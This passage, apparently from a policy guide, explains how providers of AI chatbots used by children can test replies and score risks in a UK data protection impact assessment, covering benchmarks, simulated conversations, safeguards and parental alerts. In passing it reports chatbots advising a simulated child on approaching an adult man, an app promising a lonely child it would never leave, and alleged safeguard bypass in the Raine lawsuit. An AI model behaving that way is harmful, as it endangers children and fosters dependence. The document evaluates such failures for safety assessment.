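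The age groups in these tests also differ from the Code's. KORA uses 7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17, on the grounds that younger children trust authority more and teenagers' risks are linked to identity and social pressure. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) uses only 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. The Code separates 13- to 15-year-olds from 16- and 17-year-olds, so a provider that borrows either set of tests would have to split the oldest group in the same way. Otherwise a good average for teenagers could hide poor replies to 13-year-olds.

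### Tests of single replies

In the simplest test, the assessor sends one message, grades the reply and starts a new chat. A computer can do this thousands of times and repeat it whenever the model changes. A fixed set of such tests, with rules for scoring them, is called a benchmark.

Early child-safety benchmarks mainly tested whether the model refused. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested whether six models would refuse unsuitable questions from children, and found that the results varied widely with the model and its standing instructions. Refusals are easy to count, but they can leave a child without the help they need. Arif and colleagues therefore scored replies from 1 to 5 on several measures, including safe content, age-appropriate language, emotional support and sensible boundaries. They found that 83.8% of replies to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate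 guidance, many of which would have passed a test that looked only for refusals.

KIDBench, a benchmark covering children aged 7 to 11, tested 13 models on 500 questions in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with wording that suggested a child, and with an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11. With no sign of a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Childlike wording raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by another 0.78. Every model scored above 3.8 when the age was stated, and the best reached 4.98.

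When a model has no reason to think the user is a child, its lower scores are a reasonable guide to the answers children get if the service treats them as adults, including children whom an age predictor misses. But it would be unfair to blame the model for giving an adult's answer in those conversations.

KORA found a similar effect in a separate test of 32 models. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* that the models failed nearly half the scenarios on average, and that telling them the child's age raised their scores by 26 points. This matters for a DPIA because a user's age is personal data, and the provider decides whether the model receives it. A provider could therefore make many replies safer by changing how it uses data, even when the replies don't otherwise involve the child's personal details.

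Knowing a child's age helps only if the provider uses it. Google knows children's ages from their supervised accounts, but Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* reports that Google's chatbot for under-13s gave a 5-year-old and a 12-year-old the same answers. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, recognised that this might protect privacy but thought it made the answers less suitable.

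Single-reply tests can also reveal mistakes that a general safety filter would miss. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be the person harming the child. Of these, 24.6% recommended talking to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be responsible, and only 30.8% clearly recommended someone outside the situation. A simple filter would probably approve advice to "tell a trusted adult" because it sounds safe.

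One language model graded all the KIDBench replies, and the researchers did not check its scores directly against experts' scores. Good results in English may not carry over to other languages. When the researchers translated the questions, replies in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in English, with the largest drops among smaller models. A UK provider should test its chatbot in the languages that children speak at home as well as in English.

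If a chatbot passes all *n* independent tests, the assessor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Passing 30 tests is therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 300 tests without a failure to lower that limit to 1%. These figures assume that the test questions resemble the ones children ask.

### Simulated conversations

A good score on single replies is weak evidence that a long conversation will be safe. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in a conversation of 50 would be 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. In practice the replies are not independent, because the chatbot bases each reply on the earlier conversation, so one harmful reply can lead to more.

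A multi-turn test measures how a chatbot behaves over a whole conversation. Researchers can't ask thousands of real children to discuss distressing subjects, so they usually have a second language model play the child. For the second part of KIDBench, Arif and colleagues gave this simulated child 100 scenarios, each with a goal, such as finding out what a phrase used by older pupils means. In each scenario, the simulated child asked five questions, adapting each to the previous reply, and a third model graded every answer.

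Many models did worse as the conversation went on. The decline was steepest in several smaller or older models, while stronger ones, including the Claude, Gemini and GPT models in the test, were fairly stable. Telling the model the child's age raised its scores throughout, but did not significantly slow the decline. The largest average gap between a model's first reply and its worst later one was 0.959 points on the five-point scale. The steady downward trend across turns is better evidence of decline than this gap, which is somewhat inflated because the lowest of four later scores will usually fall below the first just by chance.

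Perhaps more surprisingly, the models got worse by giving more generic refusals and less emotional support, generally without producing more harmful content. A chatbot that becomes less supportive with each question could harm a 9-year-old who is trying to explain a problem at home, even if it never produces prohibited content.

Other researchers have extended the method to older children. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) simulated children at four stages of development and scored their conversations for privacy, misinformation, emotional support and six other aspects of safety. It found weaknesses in several models, which varied with the age of the simulated child. The company apgard adapted KORA's tests to young people's mental wellbeing, and 24 child clinicians and youth safety experts reviewed the approach. The company never used the model it was testing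 as the judge, which is sensible because a model might score replies that resemble its own too favourably.

The main weakness of these tests is the simulated child. Three people checked 100 of the simulated child's questions in KIDBench and judged 70% clearly childlike, 26% to have minor problems and 4% unlike a child. Real children also change the subject, misspell words, and leave and come back angry. A five-question test also takes only a few minutes, so it cannot show what happens after a month of use.

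### Testing the product as a child would use it

The tests above mostly examine the underlying model, but children use a finished product that adds filters, standing instructions, memory and account settings. KORA states that its model tests do not capture filters applied after the reply, referral to human staff or parental controls. A company that buys in another developer's model therefore cannot rely on that model's benchmark score in its own DPIA.

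KORA later tested 11 products through the apps that children use. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations with a simulated child, aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17, received a failing grade. Most apps handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse and hate speech well but were worse at detecting grooming, emotional attachment and privacy risks. Seven of the 11 advised the simulated child on how to get closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted the child's full name, address and school routine without a warning.

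KORA also checked each app's design, including its sign-up process, settings and privacy policy. The apps generally looked safer on those checks than in the conversations, so an assessor who examined only settings and policies for a DPIA would have got too favourable a picture.

The overall failure rate is more reliable than the result for any one app on any one risk, because KORA held only four conversations per risk with each app. An app that failed 10% of such conversations would still have a 66% chance of passing all four. KORA ran the tests in the United States and in English, so a UK provider could reuse the method but not the scores.

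Human testers can respond to an odd reply in ways that a simulated child might not. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes researchers who pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers. Where possible they use teenage accounts with the protections switched on, and they often repeat a prompt because the reply may change. They set stricter standards for five severe harms, called Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and replies that reinforce beliefs out of touch with reality. For example, a chatbot must currently detect at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis.

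The organisation used this method on ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. The testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The chatbot consistently refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, the parent received no alert.

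Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the product failed on three of the five Red Lines. The teen version asked fewer follow-up questions that keep a conversation going, but it still used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even in a crisis. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work.

OpenAI's objection could matter if, for instance, its alerts depend on signals that a new test account lacks. But a real teenager's account is also new at first. If alerts had worked even half the time, independently on each account, the chance of a dozen accounts all producing none would have been less than 1 in 4,000. Common Sense Media's institute takes money from industry, including some of the companies whose products it tests, but it controls what it publishes. The funding plainly did not make this assessment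 lenient. The ICO could also use this kind of result under Standard 6 to check whether a company's product matches its promises.

Internet Matters came closer to ordinary use by keeping its test accounts active for 17 days, longer than most tests. Its researchers posed as a 12-year-old boy and a 15-year-old girl, using prompts written with help from a child counsellor. The chatbots sometimes gave unclear or incomplete advice. Children were also exposed to explicit and misogynistic content that the companies' terms prohibited for their age. However, two invented children cannot represent all children.

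Ofcom is now doing similar work. According to its *Transparency notice* (2026), its researchers planned to create accounts for fictional 13- to 17-year-olds and for adults on ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and the companion app Talkie. Comparing the two kinds of account should show whether a provider's protections for children change the chatbot's replies. Ofcom expected to finish by the end of 2026 and publish its findings soon afterwards.

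### Emotional reliance

A child can come to depend on a chatbot even if a tester would mark none of its replies as harmful. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (24 November 2026) is about what AI companions could mean for online safety. In its account of the paper, Children of the Digital Age explains that the risk may lie in how the relationship develops over time, and gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends. Each answer might be sensible, but the child could stop trying to resolve disagreements directly with those friends. Researchers do not yet know how often this happens or how it affects children.

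In the Internet Matters survey, 35% of children who used chatbots said that talking to one was like talking to a friend. The share was 50% among vulnerable children, whom the charity defined as those with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help. Nearly a quarter of vulnerable users said they talked to chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, about twice the share among all child users. A provider that tests only with imaginary children who are confident and well supported would overlook the group most likely to become reliant on chatbots.

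Using chatbots for mental health support may be much less common. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had done so, with higher rates among marginalised and vulnerable young people. The research suggests that they used chatbots alongside other help, not instead of it. A chatbot that refused to discuss feelings at all might deprive these teenagers of something useful.

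It is harder to establish whether chatbots make children lonelier or lonely children use chatbots more. A US survey described in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) found a link between children's mental health and how they used chatbots, but either could be causing the other. According to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*, the UK's AI Security Institute saw users of a Character.AI forum reporting symptoms like withdrawal when the service was down. People who post during an outage are probably among the heaviest users, so their posts can't show how common these symptoms are.

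In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI tried to separate cause from effect by randomly assigning 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not control how much each person used it, so it remains uncertain whether heavier use led to loneliness and dependence or the reverse. The study also did not include children.

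Before launch, an assessor can test for behaviour that might encourage reliance, such as replies that make it harder for a child to leave. KORA found one app that promised a lonely 10-year-old that it would never leave and would keep the child's secret. To learn whether children actually become dependent, a provider has to follow real use over weeks or months.

### What developers publish about minors

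Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, reporting the results of their safety tests. The "child safety" results in these cards can be misleading for a DPIA because the tests have mostly measured whether the model helps an adult to sexualise or exploit children. That testing is essential, but it does not cover how the model treats a child who is using it.

Tests of mental health conversations are more relevant. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. For conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, the rate rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and the company added emotional reliance the following month. It did not give separate results for under-18s.

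Anthropic's results from December 2025 show more clearly why the length of a test matters. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. The figure fell to 86% in conversations of several turns, and to 70% when the model took over partway through real conversations that older versions had begun. The three tests used different material, so length does not explain the whole difference. Still, a DPIA that quoted only the first figure would be much too reassuring. Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use Claude, and it did not report results for them.

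Developers have also published rules for how their models should treat teenagers. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage support from people offline. An assessor can use these rules as a list of things to test, but the rules do not show how often the model follows them.

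Both companies have since replaced the models behind these figures, so an assessor should ask the developer for results from the exact version that children will use. Those results should include the number of turns in the conversations, the ages tested and the failures for each harm. If the developer has not tested under-18s separately, the provider will have to test them itself.

### Monitoring after launch

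Once children are using the chatbot, the provider can study real conversations. It can count how often filters detect a crisis, read a small sample of replies and look for patterns in complaints. Monitoring can reveal new slang and uses that testers may not have thought to simulate.

A provider that reviews only flagged chats will learn mostly about dangers its filters already detect. A child who relies on the chatbot slightly more each week may never trigger a filter. Reading more conversations would help, but it would intrude considerably on children's privacy. In its DPIA, the provider therefore has to treat monitoring as another use of children's data and justify how much monitoring it needs.

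People outside the AI companies can do little of this testing. Children of the Digital Age describes earlier research in which researchers could see what young people had typed but not the replies. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data, because only the companies can see when children become distressed or how their reliance changes. Until companies share this data, the ICO and independent researchers will depend heavily on what providers choose to look for.

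### Why an assessment finished before launch can miss harm

A provider cannot test every conversation in advance, because messages and replies can vary without limit. Safeguards can weaken as a chat gets longer, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. A child's dependence on a chatbot can take weeks to build, longer than most tests last.

The provider may also replace the model after the DPIA is complete, and a newer model is not always safer for children. In KORA's tests of 32 models, which Herlin describes, OpenAI's score rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. The score for xAI's Grok fell by about 11 points over three consecutive releases, while Anthropic's models improved steadily.

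A lawsuit against OpenAI involves most of these problems. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued the company that August. They alleged that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that within months it had become his closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also alleged that its safeguards failed over long conversations, that he could get round them by saying he was writing a story, and that it gave him information that helped him end his life. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before his death.

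These are the family's allegations, not findings by a court. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI had earlier said that safeguards could weaken in long chats, but it was speaking generally and did not concede that this had caused his death.

Raine's family alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that nobody intervened. If that is correct, a DPIA that described the filter and what happened after it flagged a message could have exposed the missing response before launch, without anyone having to predict what ChatGPT would say to him.

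Defenders of the Code can reasonably reply that it expects organisations to revisit the DPIA after launch. The ICO requires a new assessment before any significant change to the processing, and says that a new public concern about a feature or a risk to children may prompt a review. The Raine case and Ofcom's paper on AI companions both seem to be grounds for such a review. In its audit advice, *Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs)*, the ICO also tells organisations to review their DPIAs regularly, particularly if they change what a service does or how people use it.

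The reply is convincing about the provider's duty, but it leaves two practical problems. A provider could argue that a new model handling the same data is not a significant change to the processing, and public concern only "may" prompt a review. Public concern also tends to arise after children have been harmed. A provider can deal with both problems by writing its own triggers into the DPIA. It could rerun the full set of scenarios, including long conversations, before each change of model or standing instructions, and delay the change if the results for any age group get worse. It could also commit to a review when complaints rise or when a regulator publishes new tests, as Ofcom is due to do shortly after the end of 2026.

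## Scoring the risks and choosing safeguards

Testing gives a provider failure rates, such as two unsafe replies in every hundred conversations about self-harm. At Step 5 of the DPIA, the provider uses those rates to score the risk of each harm as low, medium or high. It then chooses safeguards and scores the risk that remains with them in place, called the residual risk. If the residual risk is high, the provider has to consult the ICO before launch, which gives a provider that wants to launch quickly a reason to score it as medium.

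### The ICO's risk matrix

The ICO recommends scoring risks with a matrix. The provider rates the likelihood of each harm as remote, possible or probable, and its severity as minimal, significant or severe. Together, the two ratings give an overall level of risk. The ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* allows a provider to use another method, as long as its assessment is objective.

The ICO's sample assessments show how the ratings combine. The first four scores below come from the *Step 5* page for a children's tablet, and the last comes from the *Step 5* page for a game.

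| Harm in the sample | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised content shows a child self-harm material or wrong health information | Possible | Severe | High |
| Personalisation keeps a child playing for too long | Possible | Significant | Medium |
| A lack of age checks lets a child reach unlawful sexual content | Remote | Severe | Medium |
| The service shares data about a child's identity with other users | Remote | Significant | Medium |
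| Abuse drives a child out of an online community | Remote | Minimal | Low |

The entry on self-harm material is the closest to a chatbot's risks. A reply that encourages a child to self-harm could clearly lead to severe harm, so the overall score depends on whether the provider rates the likelihood as remote or possible.

Under the Code, a small chance of serious harm can be a high risk. The ICO's general guidance adds that the chance must be more than remote, but any significant possibility of very serious harm may be enough to make the risk high. A 1% chance that a child is badly injured can therefore be a higher risk than a 90% chance that a child loses an hour's sleep.

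The ICO also tells providers to take a precautionary approach to severity, because some children are less resilient than others, and notes that a risk may be high for one age range and lower for another. A provider shouldn't copy the scores from an assessment of adult users. The ICO's *Risk assessment and age assurance* says that harms are in many cases both more likely and more severe for children.

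The ICO does not attach numbers to "remote", "possible" or "probable", so two honest assessors can put the same test result in different columns, especially if they are counting different things.

### What to count

Take the chatbot from the age prediction example, which has 1 million child users. Suppose each child has 10 conversations a week, 1 conversation in 1,000 touches on self-harm, and the chatbot gives an unsafe reply in 2% of those. The children have 10 million conversations a week, of which 10,000 touch on self-harm and 200 contain an unsafe reply. An assessor could describe this risk in at least four ways:

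| What the assessor counts | Result |
|---|---|
| One conversation | A 1 in 50,000 chance of an unsafe reply |
| The whole service | 200 unsafe replies a week |
| One child over a year, if the risk is the same for every child | About a 1% chance |
| One child over a year, if 20,000 children have all the conversations about self-harm | About a 41% chance for each of them |

The third figure comes from 520 conversations a year, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of an unsafe reply. The fourth comes from 10,000 conversations a week among 20,000 children, which is one every two weeks for each child, or 26 a year. The chance that at least one of the 26 contains an unsafe reply is 1 − 0.98<sup>26</sup>, or 41%.

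The chatbot gives about 10,400 unsafe replies a year whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated. If the risk is spread evenly, the replies reach about 10,300 children, almost all of them once. If it is concentrated, the replies reach about 8,200 children who are already talking about self-harm, and about 1,900 of those children get two or more.

The real pattern is probably closer to the concentrated case, since a child thinking about self-harm is likely to mention it more than once. An assessor who recorded only "1 in 50,000" would be tempted to call the likelihood remote, which would make the overall risk medium. Looking at the 20,000 children instead gives a figure of 41%, which no assessor could reasonably call remote.

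The Code's instruction to consider less resilient children supports scoring the most exposed group separately. The total also matters, because the ICO's *Assessing likelihood and magnitude of impacts* asks for the scale of an impact as well as its severity. The best approach is to report all four figures and base the score on the group with the highest risk.

These are chances of an unsafe reply, but the matrix is for scoring harm, and most children who get an unsafe reply will not hurt themselves because of it. If, to take an invented figure, one unsafe reply in 1,000 contributed to a serious injury, the service would contribute to about ten a year. A provider would struggle to estimate the real figure. But ten serious injuries a year would be hard to dismiss as remote, even though they would affect only 1 in 100,000 of the service's child users.

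### How many tests a score needs

The provider has to estimate the 2% failure rate from tests. A chatbot with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing all *n* tests by luck. The provider needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives the 3/*n* limit for a clean run. A chatbot that fails 2% of the time has a 55% chance of passing 30 tests in a row, but only about a 5% chance of passing 150.

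| Claimed rate of unsafe replies | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Yearly chance for each of the 20,000 children at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 150 | About 240 | 41% |
| Below 0.5% | 600 | About 950 | 12% |
| Below 0.04% | About 7,500 | About 11,900 | 1% |

Even after 600 tests without a failure, the yearly chance of an unsafe reply for each child in the exposed group could still be as high as 12%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 7,500 tests without a failure. A computer can run that many, but specialists would struggle to write that many realistic situations.

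The tests also have to be independent. Six hundred rewordings of one question mostly measure how the chatbot answers that question. If the claim is about conversations, each test should be a whole conversation. A provider that wants to claim "below 0.5%" separately for 13- to 15-year-olds and for 16- and 17-year-olds needs 600 tests for each group.

Repeating the tests until a run is clean can also mislead. Suppose a provider runs 150 tests, sees a failure, adjusts the chatbot and starts again with new tests. If the adjustments don't help and the true failure rate stays at 2%, the chatbot still has about a 39% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. The DPIA should therefore list every run, including the failed ones. Reusing the same questions after fixing the failures would be worse, because the provider would have adjusted the chatbot to pass them.

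Complaints are useful evidence of annoyance and obvious faults, but the ICO warns that feedback is less suitable for detecting harms that children can't see. A child given dangerous dieting advice may think it was good and never report it.

### The safeguards in current use

When processing poses a particularly high risk, the ICO expects measures that significantly reduce the risk and evidence that those measures work. There is fairly good evidence of how some safeguards change a chatbot's replies, but much less evidence of how they affect children.

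Many of the examples come from ChatGPT because OpenAI has published details of its teen settings. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

**Age-specific behaviour.** The provider tells the model the user's age group and instructs it to respond differently to children. In KORA's tests, models scored 26 points higher when they were given the child's age, which is good evidence that this can improve replies. According to the ICO's 2024 decision, Snap bases each My AI user's age range on the lower of their declared and inferred ages. This rule is cautious because a 14-year-old who claims to be 19 can still get the younger settings if Snap's estimate is right.

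Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's teen version must not use romantic language or terms of endearment, and that OpenAI has strengthened the instruction not to suggest that it has feelings. But teenagers can make it warmer and more enthusiastic. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* suggests that this may conflict with the aim of preventing emotional dependence. A tester can easily check whether the chatbot calls a child "darling", but it takes much longer to find out whether avoiding such language makes the child less attached to it.

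**Limits on role-play.** OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its parental controls announcement, says that a teenager's account gets extra content protections once a parent links their account to it. These reduce sexual, romantic and violent role-play, graphic content, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals. Only the parent can turn them off, though OpenAI acknowledges that someone can deliberately get round them. In independent tests, Common Sense Media found that the later teen version consistently refused explicit sexual role-play. That result does not cover a story that becomes romantic gradually over several weeks.

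**Crisis referral.** When a filter detects possible self-harm, the chatbot can give the child a helpline number and encourage them to contact a trusted adult. It can also hand the conversation to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens* describes a "safety router" that sends emotional requests to more restrictive models.

The filter has to work quickly enough to affect the reply. According to Fox News, former safety researchers explained that earlier moderation systems checked content afterwards, so harmful conversations could continue. OpenAI says it now checks text, images and audio in real time. Tests can show whether the chatbot offers help, but not whether a child calls a helpline. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued in its defence that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which suggests that the number of referrals is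 poor evidence of protection.

**Turning memory off** prevents the chatbot from saving a child's disclosure and bringing it up in a later, unrelated conversation. The case for this safeguard rests mainly on how the system works, so a provider needs only to confirm that the switch works. It has no effect on harm within a single conversation. OpenAI lets parents turn memory off, but the example settings screen in its 2025 announcement shows saved memories and model training both switched on. For UK children, the Code's standard on default settings favours having both off by default.

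The teen version of ChatGPT gives more frequent reminders to take a break during long use, including reminders that the user is talking to an AI. A new California law includes a similar notification every three hours, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. A child can quickly dismiss a reminder. If the timer restarts with each session, a child who uses the app for half an hour at a time might never see a reminder set for every three hours.

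Quiet hours, when a parent blocks ChatGPT, should help children sleep more than reminders do, though a child could switch to another chatbot. A provider could test whether reminders work by showing them at different times to randomly chosen groups and comparing how many children stop and don't return that night.

**Parental controls.** Several of these settings depend on a parent and teenager linking their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other has to accept. The teenager can end the link, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement" with the controls since their launch but gives no number. Torney and Radesky don't know how many families have linked accounts, but say that experience with social media suggests most families get little help from such controls because people don't understand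 or adopt them.

If only one child in ten has a linked account, a setting that works every time still protects only 10% of children. The ICO tells providers to look for safeguards that don't depend on a child reading a privacy notice, and the same reasoning applies to safeguards that depend on a parent finding a settings page. Snapchat's My AI has a simpler control that lets parents see whether their teenager is using it and turn it off, though turning it off also removes any benefit the teenager was getting.

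### How accurate an alert has to be

Alerting a parent is the most ambitious of these safeguards because it tries to bring in someone who can help. When ChatGPT's systems detect possible self-harm on a linked account, a person reviews the conversation. If there are signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI added alerts for teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity in July 2026, and for certain situations involving eating disorders in August.

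The filter that starts this process has to look at every conversation on the accounts it covers. Suppose the imaginary service's filter catches 95% of conversations that touch on self-harm and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each week, it would correctly flag 9,500 of the 10,000 conversations about self-harm and miss 500. It would also wrongly flag about 99,900 of the other 9,990,000, so fewer than one alert in eleven would be correct.

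The average child would generate about five false alerts a year. A parent who received them all would soon stop reading them. For roughly half of its alerts to be correct, the filter would have to misfire on only about 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

Human review can remove most of the false alerts before they reach a parent, but someone has to read every flag. OpenAI says that full-time employees review all flagged content first and that it aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The imaginary service would have about 109,400 flags a week, or 650 an hour. If each took five minutes to review, it would need about 54 reviewers on duty day and night, and more during busy evenings. An expert quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* thinks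 that meeting the one-hour target would probably take a global workforce.

Eating disorders pose a different problem because the signs are so common. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist quoted by Engadget, cites a 2023 meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. That would be 220,000 children on the imaginary service. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, and many of these children would never mention food to a chatbot. Still, a filter triggered by any sign of disordered eating could alert a large share of families. The provider would therefore have to decide how serious the signs must be before it contacts anyone.

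OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it thinks telling a parent unnecessarily is better than staying silent. This is reasonable if false alarms are rare, but Torney and Radesky say they do not know how often OpenAI's systems fail to send an alert or how long alerts take to arrive. Common Sense Media's tests, in which more than a dozen linked accounts produced no alerts, suggest that missed alerts can be the bigger problem. Alerts also don't help children without linked accounts. If one child in ten had a linked account, and those children raised self-harm as often as the others, at most 950 of the 10,000 weekly conversations could lead to a correct alert.

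### Monitoring and the child's privacy

The filter's health labels are themselves sensitive data, and human review exposes much more of it. On the imaginary service, staff would read about 99,900 conversations a week that had nothing to do with self-harm. Some would contain a child's worries about sexuality, religion or a parent's illness.

The data minimisation standard need not rule out checking messages for signs of danger. The chatbot already has to process each message to answer it, so checking it at the same time adds little intrusion if the provider immediately discards the result when the check finds nothing. Most of the intrusion comes later, when the provider stores the result, shows the conversation to a reviewer or tells a parent.

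A provider can require more certainty as a safeguard's consequences for the child become more serious. An unneeded helpline number does the child very little harm, so a filter that only changes the chatbot's reply can be sensitive enough to misfire fairly often. Human review intrudes more and needs a stronger signal. Telling a parent can't be undone, so it needs the strongest evidence, except where the child's life appears to be in immediate danger and waiting would be worse.

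A second automatic check would reduce the number of conversations that people read. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, independently of the first filter's errors. Reviewers would then see about 19,000 conversations a week instead of 109,400, and 9,025 of them would be correctly flagged. The check would keep about 90,000 unrelated conversations from reviewers each week, but the system would miss 975 conversations about self-harm instead of 500. That trade-off looks acceptable if the chatbot still responds well in the 475 additional missed conversations, and a very bad one if the alert is the child's only protection.

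The provider also has to limit what happens to flagged material. It could show the reviewer only the relevant passage and the messages around it, delete dismissed flags within days, and prohibit using the labels for advertising or general training. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents have no access to their teenager's conversations by default, and an alert contains only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager. Such an alert is much less intrusive than giving parents the transcript.

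Secrecy would make monitoring more intrusive. In its sample assessment for a game, the ICO lists parental monitoring without enough transparency for the child as a risk in itself and scores it as medium. Some teenagers will stop telling a chatbot about self-harm if they know it may alert their parents, and a provider should treat that as a real drawback of transparency. The drawback doesn't justify secrecy, which Standard 11 rules out, but the provider could reduce it by telling the child before it sends an alert, when it is safe to do so.

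A parent is not always the right person to alert. The expert quoted by Engadget asks whether an alert should go to a parent, the police or a crisis line. If a child's distress is about violence at home, an automatic message to the parent linked to the account could put the child in more danger. Reviewers need the authority to stop an alert and choose another route.

Data minimisation can also leave the provider without the information it needs to score a risk. To learn whether 20,000 children or a million have conversations about self-harm, it has to link flagged conversations from the same account. It could do this for a few weeks using random codes instead of names, then keep only the totals and delete the links, so that it has no permanent list of children who mentioned self-harm.

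### Re-scoring the residual risk

After choosing its safeguards, the provider records whether each one eliminates or reduces the risk, or whether the provider is accepting the risk unchanged. It may consider the costs and benefits of each measure. It then scores the risk again and should state which part of the score has changed, likelihood or severity. Better replies reduce the likelihood of harm. An alert usually arrives after an unsafe reply, so it can't make that reply less likely, but it may make the outcome less severe by bringing help sooner.

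The ICO's tablet sample is a risky template for a chatbot DPIA. In the ICO's *Step 6*, safeguards reduce seven of the eight risks to low and one to medium. The risk from content damaging to health falls from high to low, mainly because every app in the company's store is designed for children under 11 and contains nothing harmful. A chatbot provider has no such catalogue to check. The sample also gives no figures for how well its safeguards work, and the ICO warns that basing a DPIA on it does not protect a company from enforcement.

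Suppose the imaginary service improves its chatbot, which then passes all 600 new tests on self-harm. The provider can now claim a failure rate below 0.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, the chatbot would still give 50 unsafe replies a week, and each of the 20,000 most exposed children would have a 12% chance of getting at least one in a year. The possible harm is still severe even after this large improvement.

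If the provider counts conversations, the chance of an unsafe reply is now at most 1 in 200,000. It might call this remote and score the residual risk as medium, and it could then launch without consulting the ICO. If it counts the most exposed children, the same test results more naturally make the likelihood "possible", so the residual risk is high and it has to consult. The second score is better supported, because the assessment under the Code covers the impact on children, including the less resilient, and an average over ten million conversations doesn't show the higher risk to the most exposed children.

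The provider may be able to run enough tests to support a much lower failure rate, or withhold a feature from children if the failures are concentrated in that feature. The ICO expects providers to take all reasonable measures to make risks as low as practically possible. It also tells them to weigh the residual risk against the benefits for each element of the service, not for the service as a whole. The benefits of homework help therefore can't justify the risks of a romantic role-play feature that homework help doesn't need. The ICO calls a risk "intolerable" if it carries a tangible chance of breaching official standards on uses of data that harm children's wellbeing.

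### When the provider has to consult the ICO

The ICO allows a provider to accept a high risk if the benefits justify it and further safeguards are impossible or cost too much, but the provider must consult the ICO first. This requirement depends on the residual risk, so a provider whose safeguards have reduced a high risk to medium does not have to consult. In the ICO's *Step 7*, a sample sign-off form, a named person approves the residual risks, and anyone who overrules the data protection officer's advice has to give reasons. For a chatbot, the person approving the risks should see the test results and the figures for the most exposed children as well as the risk rating.

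The ICO writes within ten days to say whether it has accepted the DPIA for consultation. It then looks at the whole submission, not just the risks the provider listed, so it may notice that the provider counted only conversations. It can allow the processing, advise on further safeguards, issue a formal warning, or limit or ban the processing. A provider can appeal a limit or ban to a tribunal, but can challenge a warning only through judicial review.

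## Judging a finished assessment

A provider that scores every residual risk as low or medium does not have to send its DPIA to the ICO, so usually nobody outside the company reads it. The main exception is Snap's DPIA for My AI. The ICO obtained five versions of it and, in a decision dated 21 May 2024, explained at length why it accepted the fifth. That decision is the fullest public account of how a regulator judges a chatbot DPIA.

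### The Snap My AI case

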